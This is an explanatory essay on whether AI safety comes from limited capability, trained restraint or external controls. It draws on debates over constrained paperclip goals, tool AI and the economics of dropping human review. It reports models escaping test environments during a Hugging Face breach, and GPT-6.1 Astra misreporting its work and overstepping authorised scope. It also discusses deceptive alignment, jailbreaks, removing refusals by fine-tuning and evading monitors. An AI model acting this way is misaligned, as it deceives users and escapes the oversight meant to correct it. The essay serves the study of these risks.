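# Limited capability and built-in restraint as sources of AI safety

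## Two questions: what keeps an AI system safe, and whom does that protect?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Much of the research examines what a single system can do, what it tends to do and what constrains it. Two questions recur in this work. Have AI systems been safe so far mainly because they could not do much damage? And do the limits on one system protect anyone from a different system that lacks them?

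An AI system that has never caused harm may lack the capability, it may have been trained to hold back, or outside controls may contain it. Predicting whether it will stay safe requires knowing which, because its capabilities can grow, its training can fail, and people can neglect the controls. Knowing why one system has caused no harm doesn't show whether other systems are safe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction when it discusses how people might lose control of an AI system. The system would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability against human intentions, and a deployment environment that gave it the chance. The environment covers how critical the surrounding machinery is, what channels the system can act through and which actions it may take. A system with access to cloud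 computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both.

An AI system may therefore have a clean record because it is too weak to cause harm, because it was trained well, or because its permissions are tight. The protection from weakness disappears as models improve. Good training and tight permissions can keep working after that, but only for the system that has them.

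### Terms

A system's capability is what it can do when someone tries seriously to get it to, whether or not it normally would. A car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour has that capability even if its owner never drives that fast. Serious effort is part of the definition because casual use may bring out far less than a determined user would get from the same system.

A constraint is any limit on what a system pursues or does. A shopper with a list, twenty dollars and an hour on the parking meter has three. Restraint is a choice, by a developer or a system, not to use or release a capability it has, as when a locksmith who could open a neighbour's locked door chooses not to. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable system from causing harm, like the blade guard on a table saw. Many constraints are also safeguards, but not all are. The parking meter limits the shopper's time, but it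 wasn't installed to prevent the shopper from doing harm.

An agent is a system that takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal, such as booking a flight rather than only describing the destination. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

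Ecosystem risk is the total risk from all developers' systems together. A developer can reduce it by making its own system safer, but the total also depends on everyone else's systems. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related measure, marginal risk, which is how much a given release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. They point out that small additions can add up to a large one. Each developer can therefore be right that its own release adds little, even as the total risk rises.

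The question of whom safety protects also involves less constrained systems. A less constrained system has similar ability but lacks some of the constraints under discussion, whoever built or modified it.

### How a goal can go wrong

Developers choose an objective, a way of scoring a modern model, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model until it scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the task of closing the gap between that objective and what the programmers intended the outer alignment problem. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible induces tumours in every living person,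 because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

Inner alignment can fail even when the objective is right. Training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal may differ from the objective. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical scores, so nothing in training favours the intended goal. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. A constraint can fail because the developer states it badly, or because the model learns something else that looks the same in training, even when the constraint is stated well.

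Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to want resources and to keep running. A system that delivers parcels and one that proves theorems both do better with more money and computing power, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates, and lists information, self-enhancement and open options among the other things that help with most goals. If the idea is right, a goal that is harmless in itself can still bring an agent into conflict with people who need the same resources or want to turn it off.

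Philosophers disagree about how much follows from the claim that power would help with many goals. Thorstad distinguishes it from the claim that agents will pursue power, and from the stronger claim that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law. Arguments for catastrophe need the strongest claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading defences do not establish it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on the narrower point that moving from "survival is useful" to "the system will resist shutdown" requires substantial extra assumptions.

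These objections do not refute the modest claim. The bank example also can be used to support either side, since a set of constraints keeps the philosopher out of the vault, and someone with the same uses for money but no scruples would have a reason to go in.

### Where a limit can sit

There are at least six places to put a limit on an AI system, and different people can remove it from each.

- In the model's abilities. A model may lack a skill because nobody has yet managed to train it, or because the developer kept the relevant material, such as virology papers, out of the training data. The developer can undo this with more training, and so can anyone else who has the weights, the missing material and enough computing power. Ordinary progress undoes it too, when the next model is simply better. Safety researchers call a case for safety that rests here an inability argument.
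- In the task. The instructions may set a budget, a deadline or a point at which to stop. Whoever writes the instructions, usually the user, can leave these out next time.
- In trained behaviour. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they can train the refusals away again. Anyone who holds the weights can do the same by fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. Other users cannot remove a refusal, but they can sometimes get round it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to slip past it.
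- In the software around the model. Filters screen what goes in and what comes out, monitors look for signs of misuse, and a sandbox cuts an agent off from the internet or from a computer's files. A person may have to approve each action. Whoever runs the system controls all of this, which means the company in the case of a hosted chatbot and the downloader in the case of a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues warn that organisations deploying AI may face pressure to cut back on such measures when they are costly or slow to develop.
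- In who has access. A developer can keep a model private, offer it through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights. The developer can loosen this limit at any time, and a thief who copies the weights loosens it without asking. Publication is final. Hosting sites can take a model down, but they cannot reach the copies on other people's machines.
- In the developer's policy. A company may promise to hold a model back, or to add safeguards, once its abilities pass a certain level. The company's leadership can rewrite the promise unless a law or a contract stands behind it.

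The usual advice is to combine several safeguards, so that if one fails the others still hold. That works best when no single person can remove them all. Someone with a downloaded copy of the model can drop the filters, ignore the usage policy and fine-tune away the refusals in one sitting, after which only the model's limited capability restricts what they can do with it.

All six constrain a particular system or company. Bengio and colleagues point out that the existence of effective technical safeguards does not ensure safety, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt them.

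### The dispute

One side expects constraints to arrive along with capability, because a system without them would not work well enough for anyone to want it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) adds that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow the rules than staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw, and buyers of AI may feel the same. But Grace also notes that some of the damage falls on third parties, so the market will probably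 settle on systems that pursue their goals more aggressively than is good for society.

The other side answers that someone can build a system without the constraints. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful builder who solves every technical difficulty and produces a harmless AI. A careless neighbour sees how good it is, builds another, and gets it wrong, and the careful builder's success does nothing to prevent this. In dynomight's view, the harmless AI could protect people from other AIs only if its safety measures put it at no disadvantage, if it had a lead that no rival could close, or if it stopped anyone else from building an AI at all. An AI that its safety measures have made slower, less informed or more restricted in its actions loses to a rival without them.

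The two sides are partly arguing about the safety of different people. The paperclip robot fails its own owner, so the owner fixes it. But a system that harms strangers, or does harm that its owner wants, can pass every test the owner chooses to run. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on the market to deal with that case. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and they look to resilience for protection, meaning defences that limit the damage no matter whose system causes it. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to about whether one system's limits restrain another.

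How much power an AI system loses to its constraints still divides them. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky considers AI systems that are short-sighted, narrow or unambitious by design. He guesses that developers will eventually build very powerful systems whose limits keep them relatively safe, but that systems without such limits will eventually be more powerful still. Limited systems might do useful work in the meantime, such as safety research or patching the security holes that a dangerous AI would exploit, but the outcome would then depend on how long developers were willing to stay with the weaker kind. The more power the limits take away, the more reason each developer has to drop them.

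The eight cases below are two proposals from the theoretical debate, one formal safety argument, and five episodes from 2025 and 2026. The aim in each is to find out what kept the system safe, who could remove it, and whether it also protected against systems that other people built.

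## The paperclip factory with a budget and a deadline: are constraints part of doing the task?

Russell's cancer-curing machine induces tumours because nobody told it not to. Newcomers to the example tend to propose the obvious fix, which is to add limits to the goal. They might suggest making as many paperclips as possible without displeasing anyone. A critic usually replies that the machine could drug the whole population into contentment and carry on making paperclips. If the newcomer forbids injections, the critic switches to knockout gas. After more rounds of this, the critic tends to conclude that no list of limits will ever be long enough.

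One defender of constraints replied in an online exchange that a loophole shows only that a goal isn't perfectly safe, not that it is as dangerous as the one before it. The critic's conclusion follows only if the chance of a successful takeover stays above some high floor no matter how many constraints people add, a premise the defender calls the unbeatability hypothesis. If the premise is false, the game looks more like debugging. To illustrate, the machine might have a 99% chance of overwhelming humanity under the first goal, 90% after one more constraint and 80% after another, so it makes sense to keep adding constraints.

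The argument then depends on two levels of ability. X is the ability a system needs to take over the world without constraints, and Y is the ability it needs to do so within a given set of constraints. Y is higher than X, and the gap can be large. Many people could train to run a marathon, but no one could run one in under two hours with broken legs. The defender thinks well-chosen constraints can raise Y far above the ability of the first systems to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. More capable systems are harder to build, so the early ones will probably fall short of Y.

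So the argument still depends on limited ability. The constraints raise Y, and the system is too weak to reach it. If later systems do reach Y, that protection ends unless somebody has raised Y again by then. One critic thought it might end at once, because a machine that merely thinks much faster than people would already be superintelligent. The defender replied that speed doesn't help a system that is badly wrong about everything outside its training.

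### A million paperclips, $10,000, one year

The defender proposes three main constraints, and they work in different ways.

A bounded goal can make takeover pointless. A machine that has a paperclip factory and an order for exactly one paperclip gains nothing by conquering the world. Now suppose the order is larger, only a complete order counts, and ordinary work completes it with probability p. Conquest is then worthwhile only if it raises the machine's chance of finishing above p. If p is 99%, a plan that involves world domination must have a better than 99% chance of completing the order. Without a cap, the possible gain is every paperclip that could be made from the matter in the universe, and even a small chance of that is worth more than what ordinary work would produce. The defender estimates that a cap of a trillion paperclips reduces the possible gain by about fifty orders of magnitude.

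A strict maximiser might still pursue the last 1% of certainty. The defender would address this by writing a threshold into the order, such as asking for the paperclips with a probability of at least 95%, so that certainty beyond that has no value to the maximiser.

A time limit makes takeover harder. A machine told to make as many paperclips as it can in one minute may know how to build a factory of microscopic robots but not have time to build it. Short deadlines also guard against deception, because a machine that expects to stop in a month cannot behave well for twenty years while it gains power.

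The remaining constraint is a penalty for deaths. The machine earns nothing once its actions have killed a single person, and saving five others doesn't offset the death. The defender admits that this constraint is tricky to build but thinks it is powerful, because subjugating billions of people is far harder if the machine must avoid even one fatal accident, such as someone falling into the moat around the off switch.

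Each of these constraints leaves a loophole when used alone. With only a large cap, the machine might hide until it was strong enough to stop anyone from switching it off before it finished. With only a deadline, it could release grey goo, self-copying machines that consume everything around them and would carry on after the original machine had stopped. With only the penalty for deaths, it could fake its own destruction, flee to a distant planet and return with a way of freezing everyone alive.

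The defender therefore combines these constraints. The machine must build at most one million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any death directly or indirectly and without taking more than ten years off the life of any group of people. The deadline prevents it from hiding for decades, and the budget of a cent per paperclip leaves little money for anything except wire. Goo would break the rule against causing death. Even if the machine froze humanity within the year, it would have no reason to keep anyone frozen afterward.

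The wording still has loopholes. A machine that makes no paperclips meets the limit of one million, and one that steals what it needs stays within the budget. The clause about indirect deaths is the hardest to set. Every lorry delivery to the factory slightly raises somebody's chance of dying, so a machine that applied the clause strictly might refuse to start. The defender suggests triggering the penalty only when an action is more than about 90% likely to kill, which permits the deliveries but also permits a plan with an 80% chance of killing someone. The defender would add a running total of lost years of life and a regular audit of everything the machine has done, which would catch some such plans.

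The defender expects people to find loopholes, and asks them to keep playing for a few rounds and then compare the last loophole with the first. If the last is much harder to carry out, nobody has established the unbeatability hypothesis. That seems right, but it shows only that the risk falls, and anyone deciding whether to switch on the machine also needs to know by how much.

### Limits the customer would write anyway

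People who call constraints integral to success may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different. The first is that a limit is part of the task, so a system that breaks it has failed at the task. The second is that systems without sensible limits fail early, when little is at stake. The third is that developers who leave limits out lose customers and lose lawsuits.

The claim about the order is nearly true by definition. A buyer who ordered a million paperclips for $10,000 and received a billion, with a bill to match, would refuse delivery. Many such limits are unstated. The defender of constraints points out elsewhere that an AI asked to design a door cannot spend ten thousand years on it, because by then the design would be no use to anyone.

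But budgets and deadlines protect the buyer. Paperclip buyers don't write clauses against killing strangers, because human suppliers already observe that limit and criminal law enforces it. Somebody has to add the limit to an AI supplier, and if nobody does, people other than the buyer will suffer most.

Critics also doubted that an AI would still be useful under limits tight enough to matter. One pointed out that an AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning, and that an AI confined to small goals can't help with a problem nobody knows how to break into small pieces. *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a deeper reason for this doubt. It argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal persistently. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays to win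 whatever its opponent does, and replans around every obstacle. A system that could steer a large project through years of setbacks would need the same persistence, and people who tried to stop or alter it would be among the obstacles. On this view, a limit that removed the persistence would also make the system useless for such projects.

The defender answered that the limits can be loose. A cap of a trillion paperclips wouldn't inconvenience anyone, since the market couldn't absorb that many, and a hundred-year deadline would rule out very few projects. Either limit would still remove the astronomical gain that makes conquest attractive to a maximiser.

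That answer works for motive but much less well for opportunity. The protection against deception came from the short deadline, and a machine with a century to work has time to behave well and wait. So the defender can have limits that barely reduce the machine's usefulness or limits that leave no time for a plot, but probably not both for long projects. The critic ended the exchange unsure whether applications that need long-range, large-scale planning could be constrained much at all.

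### Early tests, customers and courts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a paperclip robot that took its instructions too literally would fail early, and they regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies the same reasoning to agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period, a design known for going wrong. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

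This is persuasive for visible faults. It is less persuasive for a system that behaves well only until it has acquired enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem, though an important one. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, and that advances in AI make deception easier to detect as well as easier to carry out. They may be right, but they are forecasting that detection will improve faster than deception. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, the essay's predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion.

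The argument also assumes that early tests are low-stakes, which is true only if the system stays inside the test environment. That assumption failed in 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model both played a part in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to find out. The company then paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring of its agents, and isolated its test environments more thoroughly to prevent models from escaping and breaking into other companies.

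The commercial claim has better, though limited, evidence. The defender of constraints remarked that even a company with no fear of extinction has to worry about lawsuits and regulators over smaller accidents. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the field both in safety and commercially. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause Waymo's success. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had funding from Alphabet, Google's parent company.

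Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counter-example. The algorithms that choose what people see are also a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills, yet market forces did little to restrain them. It is harder for the public to know what a recommendation feed did to a teenager than whose car hit someone, and even the research is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that whole industries, including steamboats, mines and meatpacking, have often neglected safety until regulators made companies bear the cost of the harm.

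So the commercial claim holds where victims can trace the harm to a product and somebody can make the seller pay. An agent that empties its own user's bank account meets both conditions, but one that its user has directed at someone else's account may meet neither. Nobody could sue after an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company's collapse would be little consolation if the company also destroyed civilisation, although they regard such a company's size as the real problem.

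### When every limit depends on the same training

The discussion so far assumes that the machine pursues the goal in its instructions. MIRI thinks getting it to do so is the bigger problem. In its view, developers can't yet "make wishes" at all, even badly worded ones, because modern training rewards behaviour they can observe and gives them no way to put a chosen goal inside a system or check that it is there. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

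The analogy can't settle what training will do to any particular model, and developers can correct a model far more deliberately than evolution corrected anyone. But the paperclip order gives no protection against this kind of failure, as its defender conceded. If the deadline depends on a computer's clock, the machine might learn to tamper with the clock. The defender suggested adding constraints on how the machine deals with the clock until tampering would take longer than the time allowed, but developers would have to instill those constraints too. The defender also hoped that training might produce some limits without anyone asking for them. For example, if developers destroyed every AI that tried to kill people, the survivors might come to treat "don't kill people" as a rule.

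Another critic objected to piling up limits. People who invent ten safeguards share a culture and a set of blind spots, so whatever defeats one safeguard may defeat the rest. Medieval France, for example, could not have made itself arbitrarily hard to invade by adding archers and walls, because a sufficiently new way of fighting would have got past them all.

Extra walls add less protection when they share a weakness. Suppose an attacker breaches each wall half the time. If the walls fail independently, the attacker gets through two of them 25% of the time and through ten about once in a thousand attempts. Suppose instead that a common weakness defeats every wall at once 20% of the time, and that otherwise each wall fails independently 37.5% of the time. A single wall still fails half the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, but the chance that all n walls fail is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375ⁿ.

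| Number of walls | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

After the third wall, more walls of the same kind add almost nothing. Getting below 20% requires addressing the weakness they share or adding a wall that doesn't have it.

The cap, the budget, the deadline and the penalty for deaths in the paperclip order share an obvious weakness, because they are all parts of one goal that a single training process has to instil. If training gives the machine some other goal, all four fail together, and adding a fifth clause would not help. The defender replied to the French example that people build these machines, much as if the French had had access to the brains of the invading army, and that some limits are physical, since nobody could conquer medieval France in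 one second. That is a good answer when something other than the machine enforces the limit. For example, a timer that cuts the power after a minute works whatever the machine has learned, provided the machine cannot reach the timer.

In practice, developers combine different kinds of constraint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers that include training the model, sandboxes, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. Some of these can work even if training fails, but the layers aren't independent. In the Hugging Face breach, containment and detection both fell short. A change that strengthens one layer can also come with a weakness in another. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that followed security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, but was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model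 writes out before answering.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved

The next model in that line, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a commercial test of the argument about constraints. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day. Its report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), described the model as better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

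It was also less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was not reliable enough to release safely. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the company's public verdict, which was milder.

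This case can be read as supporting the view that limits are part of doing the task. The scope a user authorises is the same sort of limit as the paperclip factory's budget. An agent that exceeds that scope and then misreports what it did is a worse product, and OpenAI judged this one too poor to sell even though it was more capable. Testing revealed the fault before any customer found it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Commercial pressure may have contributed, since Zeff notes that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. The public account doesn't show how much OpenAI acted from fear of bad publicity and how much from concern about harm.

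The other side can point out that OpenAI did train GPT-6.1 Astra. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra lost some of that restraint as it became more capable. If restraint came with capability, the more capable model should have behaved better. A separate test, and a company willing to act on the result, stopped the model. We can infer little from this about faults that wouldn't show up in testing.

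A model whose release is cancelled may still be available to the developer's staff and run on its computers, and one of the models in the Hugging Face breach had never been on sale. Ray reported that Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which sets out the model's safety tests, describes monitoring of everything the model does, including its chain of thought, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone uses it internally.

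OpenAI said it would turn to making its future models safer, and that it expected them to be more capable still. On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The alignment tests in the addendum check whether the model respects warnings, avoids deceiving users, and leaves alone a honeypot, which is a deliberately planted temptation to cheat.

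Customers went without the badly behaved model, but OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for customers' hardest projects. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, and High both for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. These ratings measure what the model could do, not whether it stays within its instructions. The release implies that OpenAI was satisfied on that point.

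### Somebody else's machine

The defender of the paperclip order concedes that a safe superintelligence makes no difference if somebody else builds an unsafe one first, so everyone else has to use safe systems too. One suggestion was to have the constrained AI find and stop dangerous ones early in their development.

The paperclip machine seems poorly suited to that job. To hunt its target, it would need an open-ended mission, a budget to match the target's, and permission to act against other people's property, none of which are part of its order. Loosening the limits enough to allow this would bring back much of the danger they were meant to remove.

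In a later essay the same writer set out a wider case against expecting extinction, built on a table of four kinds of AI.

| | Cannot take over the world | Can take over the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want to** | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| **Wants to** | Warning shot | Human extinction |

A flawed tool may still kill people through accidents or misuse. An AI system that only gives advice, as a map app does, would normally count as this kind of tool. A warning shot is a failed takeover attempt that alerts everybody. The essay treats AI development as a race, which humanity wins if AI systems reliably don't want to take over before any of them can.

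The writer expected humanity to win, mainly because the ability to take over the world looked so remote. A takeover requires many difficult steps, some of which can't be worked out by thinking alone. The machine would have to run experiments, which people might notice. It would have flaws in areas where nobody had trained it, and it would face rival AIs. The writer also thought AGI was at least decades away. OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra fall far short of showing that a model could take over the world, but they make it hard to rely on AI staying weak for decades.

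A critic objected that the table describes single systems, whereas the danger comes from a sequence of them. If one AI doesn't destroy the world, the critic wrote, "people will build a more capable one," as they are doing now. On this view, optimists' accounts end when one AI fails to destroy the world and leave out the more capable ones that follow.

The writer replied that events along the way affect the outcome. Suppose a rogue AI kills ten million people before anyone stops it. Governments would regulate AI, spending on safety research would rise sharply, and monitoring would tighten, so the next rogue would face a harder task. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' abilities, no rogue ever succeeds. In the best case, a thousand equally powerful safe AIs confront every rogue, and making all of them stronger would not improve the rogue's chances. Another participant argued that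 a rogue's chances depend on how much more capable it is than all the other agents, human and artificial, and hardly at all on its absolute ability.

Another commenter doubted that warning shots would help much. A weak AI might strike early because it expects stronger ones to arrive soon and get in its way. But in that case the stronger ones really are close, so there is little time to learn from the warning, and what matters is whether those stronger systems are safe.

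The Hugging Face breach was at most a very small warning shot, since nothing suggests the models were trying to take over anything. OpenAI reacted as the optimist predicts, with a pause and tighter controls. The critic's prediction also came true, because within months the company had released a more capable model, shelved another and released a third. The extra monitoring and sealed environments were OpenAI's own, so a rogue system from another developer would not have had to get past them.

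## Google Maps as a model for safe AI: the tool AI proposal

The limits on the paperclip factory restricted what the machine pursued. Another approach leaves the goal alone and removes the machine's ability to act on it. The best-known version comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute was working towards a safe agent without asking whether advanced AI had to be an agent.

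Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. When a driver wants a route, the program scores several on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. The program has no quantity of its own to maximise, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone.

In this account, a tool and an agent are both two-step programs. Both first calculate the action that would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily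 have listed its top answers with a score for each.

Earlier writers had discussed "oracles", which they usually pictured as confined agents made to answer questions. Karnofsky's tool has no wishes that confinement would frustrate. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky didn't expect it to deceive anyone deliberately. It might also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

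Among the objections Karnofsky had already heard was that a tool needs to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that his tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. Another objection was that some team would build an agent anyway, to gain power before its rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore the institute's theory of safe agents, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair criticism of the institute's plan, but in making it he also concedes that building a tool would not stop another team from building an agent.

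### When people act on the answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the display step hides much of the difficulty. The chess computer Deep Blue could tell a player to move a pawn, but the full answer to "why?" was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, perhaps no one could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted, and the user would have to trust the tool's answer.

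Rewarding the tool for accurate predictions can go wrong too. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool, which only displays answers, replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. This failure requires a program that scores an answer partly by what the reader does after reading it, which a careful designer would try to avoid. Yudkowsky argues that somebody still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics that doesn't score answers this way by accident.

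*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more general argument. An AI on computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless. It becomes useful only when people act on its answers. Suppose it may talk to just one person, Alice, who builds the technology it describes without fully understanding it. The AI can then act on the world through Alice, and it doesn't have to manipulate her because her job is to follow its instructions.

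How worrying this is depends on how much Alice can check. Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. According to Yudkowsky, researchers needed about thirty years to produce a program that solves any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, yet anyone can test one of its solutions by turning the cube. A driving route is nearly as easy to check, since most drivers would notice if it led into a lake. Testing a new drug takes years of trials, and a plan for running a country may never get a proper test. So a tool's safety depends on the user's understanding, which becomes inadequate roughly when the tool has far more information than the user, and that is also when its advice would be most useful.

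### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a user who asks a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources the user controls, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so for almost any goal the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." The plan could also be less direct, such as a complicated project that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and do whatever it recommends.

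One commenter replied that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would stop. Google Maps, for example, doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan can still be to build an agent. That seems right, but only for a tool that considers plans in which its own software is a component, whereas Google Maps ranks roads. Armstrong was confident that the argument held in a toy example, but said that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

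The title is also stronger than the argument supports. Ranking a plan first doesn't mean the tool wants it, and the user can reject the plan, though users may not. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, a system administrator said the job ordinarily involves writing a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. On this account, people turn the tool into an agent without the tool having to suggest it.

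### What human review costs

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives an economic reason why they would. It relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

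This factor stays below 1/*h* however large *s* becomes. If review takes half the time, perfect automation of everything else can at most double the speed. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay.

Keeping the reviewer also becomes a bigger drawback as the machine improves. Suppose a job needs an hour of machine work and then an hour of review.

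| Machine's speed | Time with review | Time without review | Speed gained by dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 101 times |

A firm that keeps its reviewer gets almost nothing from the second tenfold improvement, while a rival without one gets all of it.

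The calculation assumes that a person checks every job before it proceeds. Hiring more reviewers would let more jobs through but wouldn't make any single job faster. A firm could instead check a sample, or only the actions that could do real damage, which would save most of the review time but leave the other actions unchecked. Where a mistake would do far more harm than an hour's delay, the review may be worth keeping. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, or stop it in places, but expects the pressure to remain.

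Reviewers may also stop contributing much. When people first played chess with computers as partners, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions, and from around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Reviewers who rarely improve on the machine's suggestions get out of practice and begin to approve whatever it proposes. But chess only tests skill at winning, and a reviewer who can't improve a business plan might still notice that it involves fraud.

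Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system learns more from the same resources if it can choose which data to study, when to run another experiment and how long to think about a question. Researchers who examine a medical trial's results as they arrive, for instance, can often stop the trial after enrolling a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

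Behind this is what Gwern calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to take no action except to report an answer, and it is then a tool. Agents can therefore do everything tools can do and more, and the best choice from a larger set is never worse than the best choice from a smaller set inside it. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the set of things an agent can do, and V measures success at the task, then

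max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The agent does as well as the tool where acting doesn't help, and better where it does. Gwern states that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stay passive and looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. If either assumption fails, the agent may do worse than a tool that can't act.

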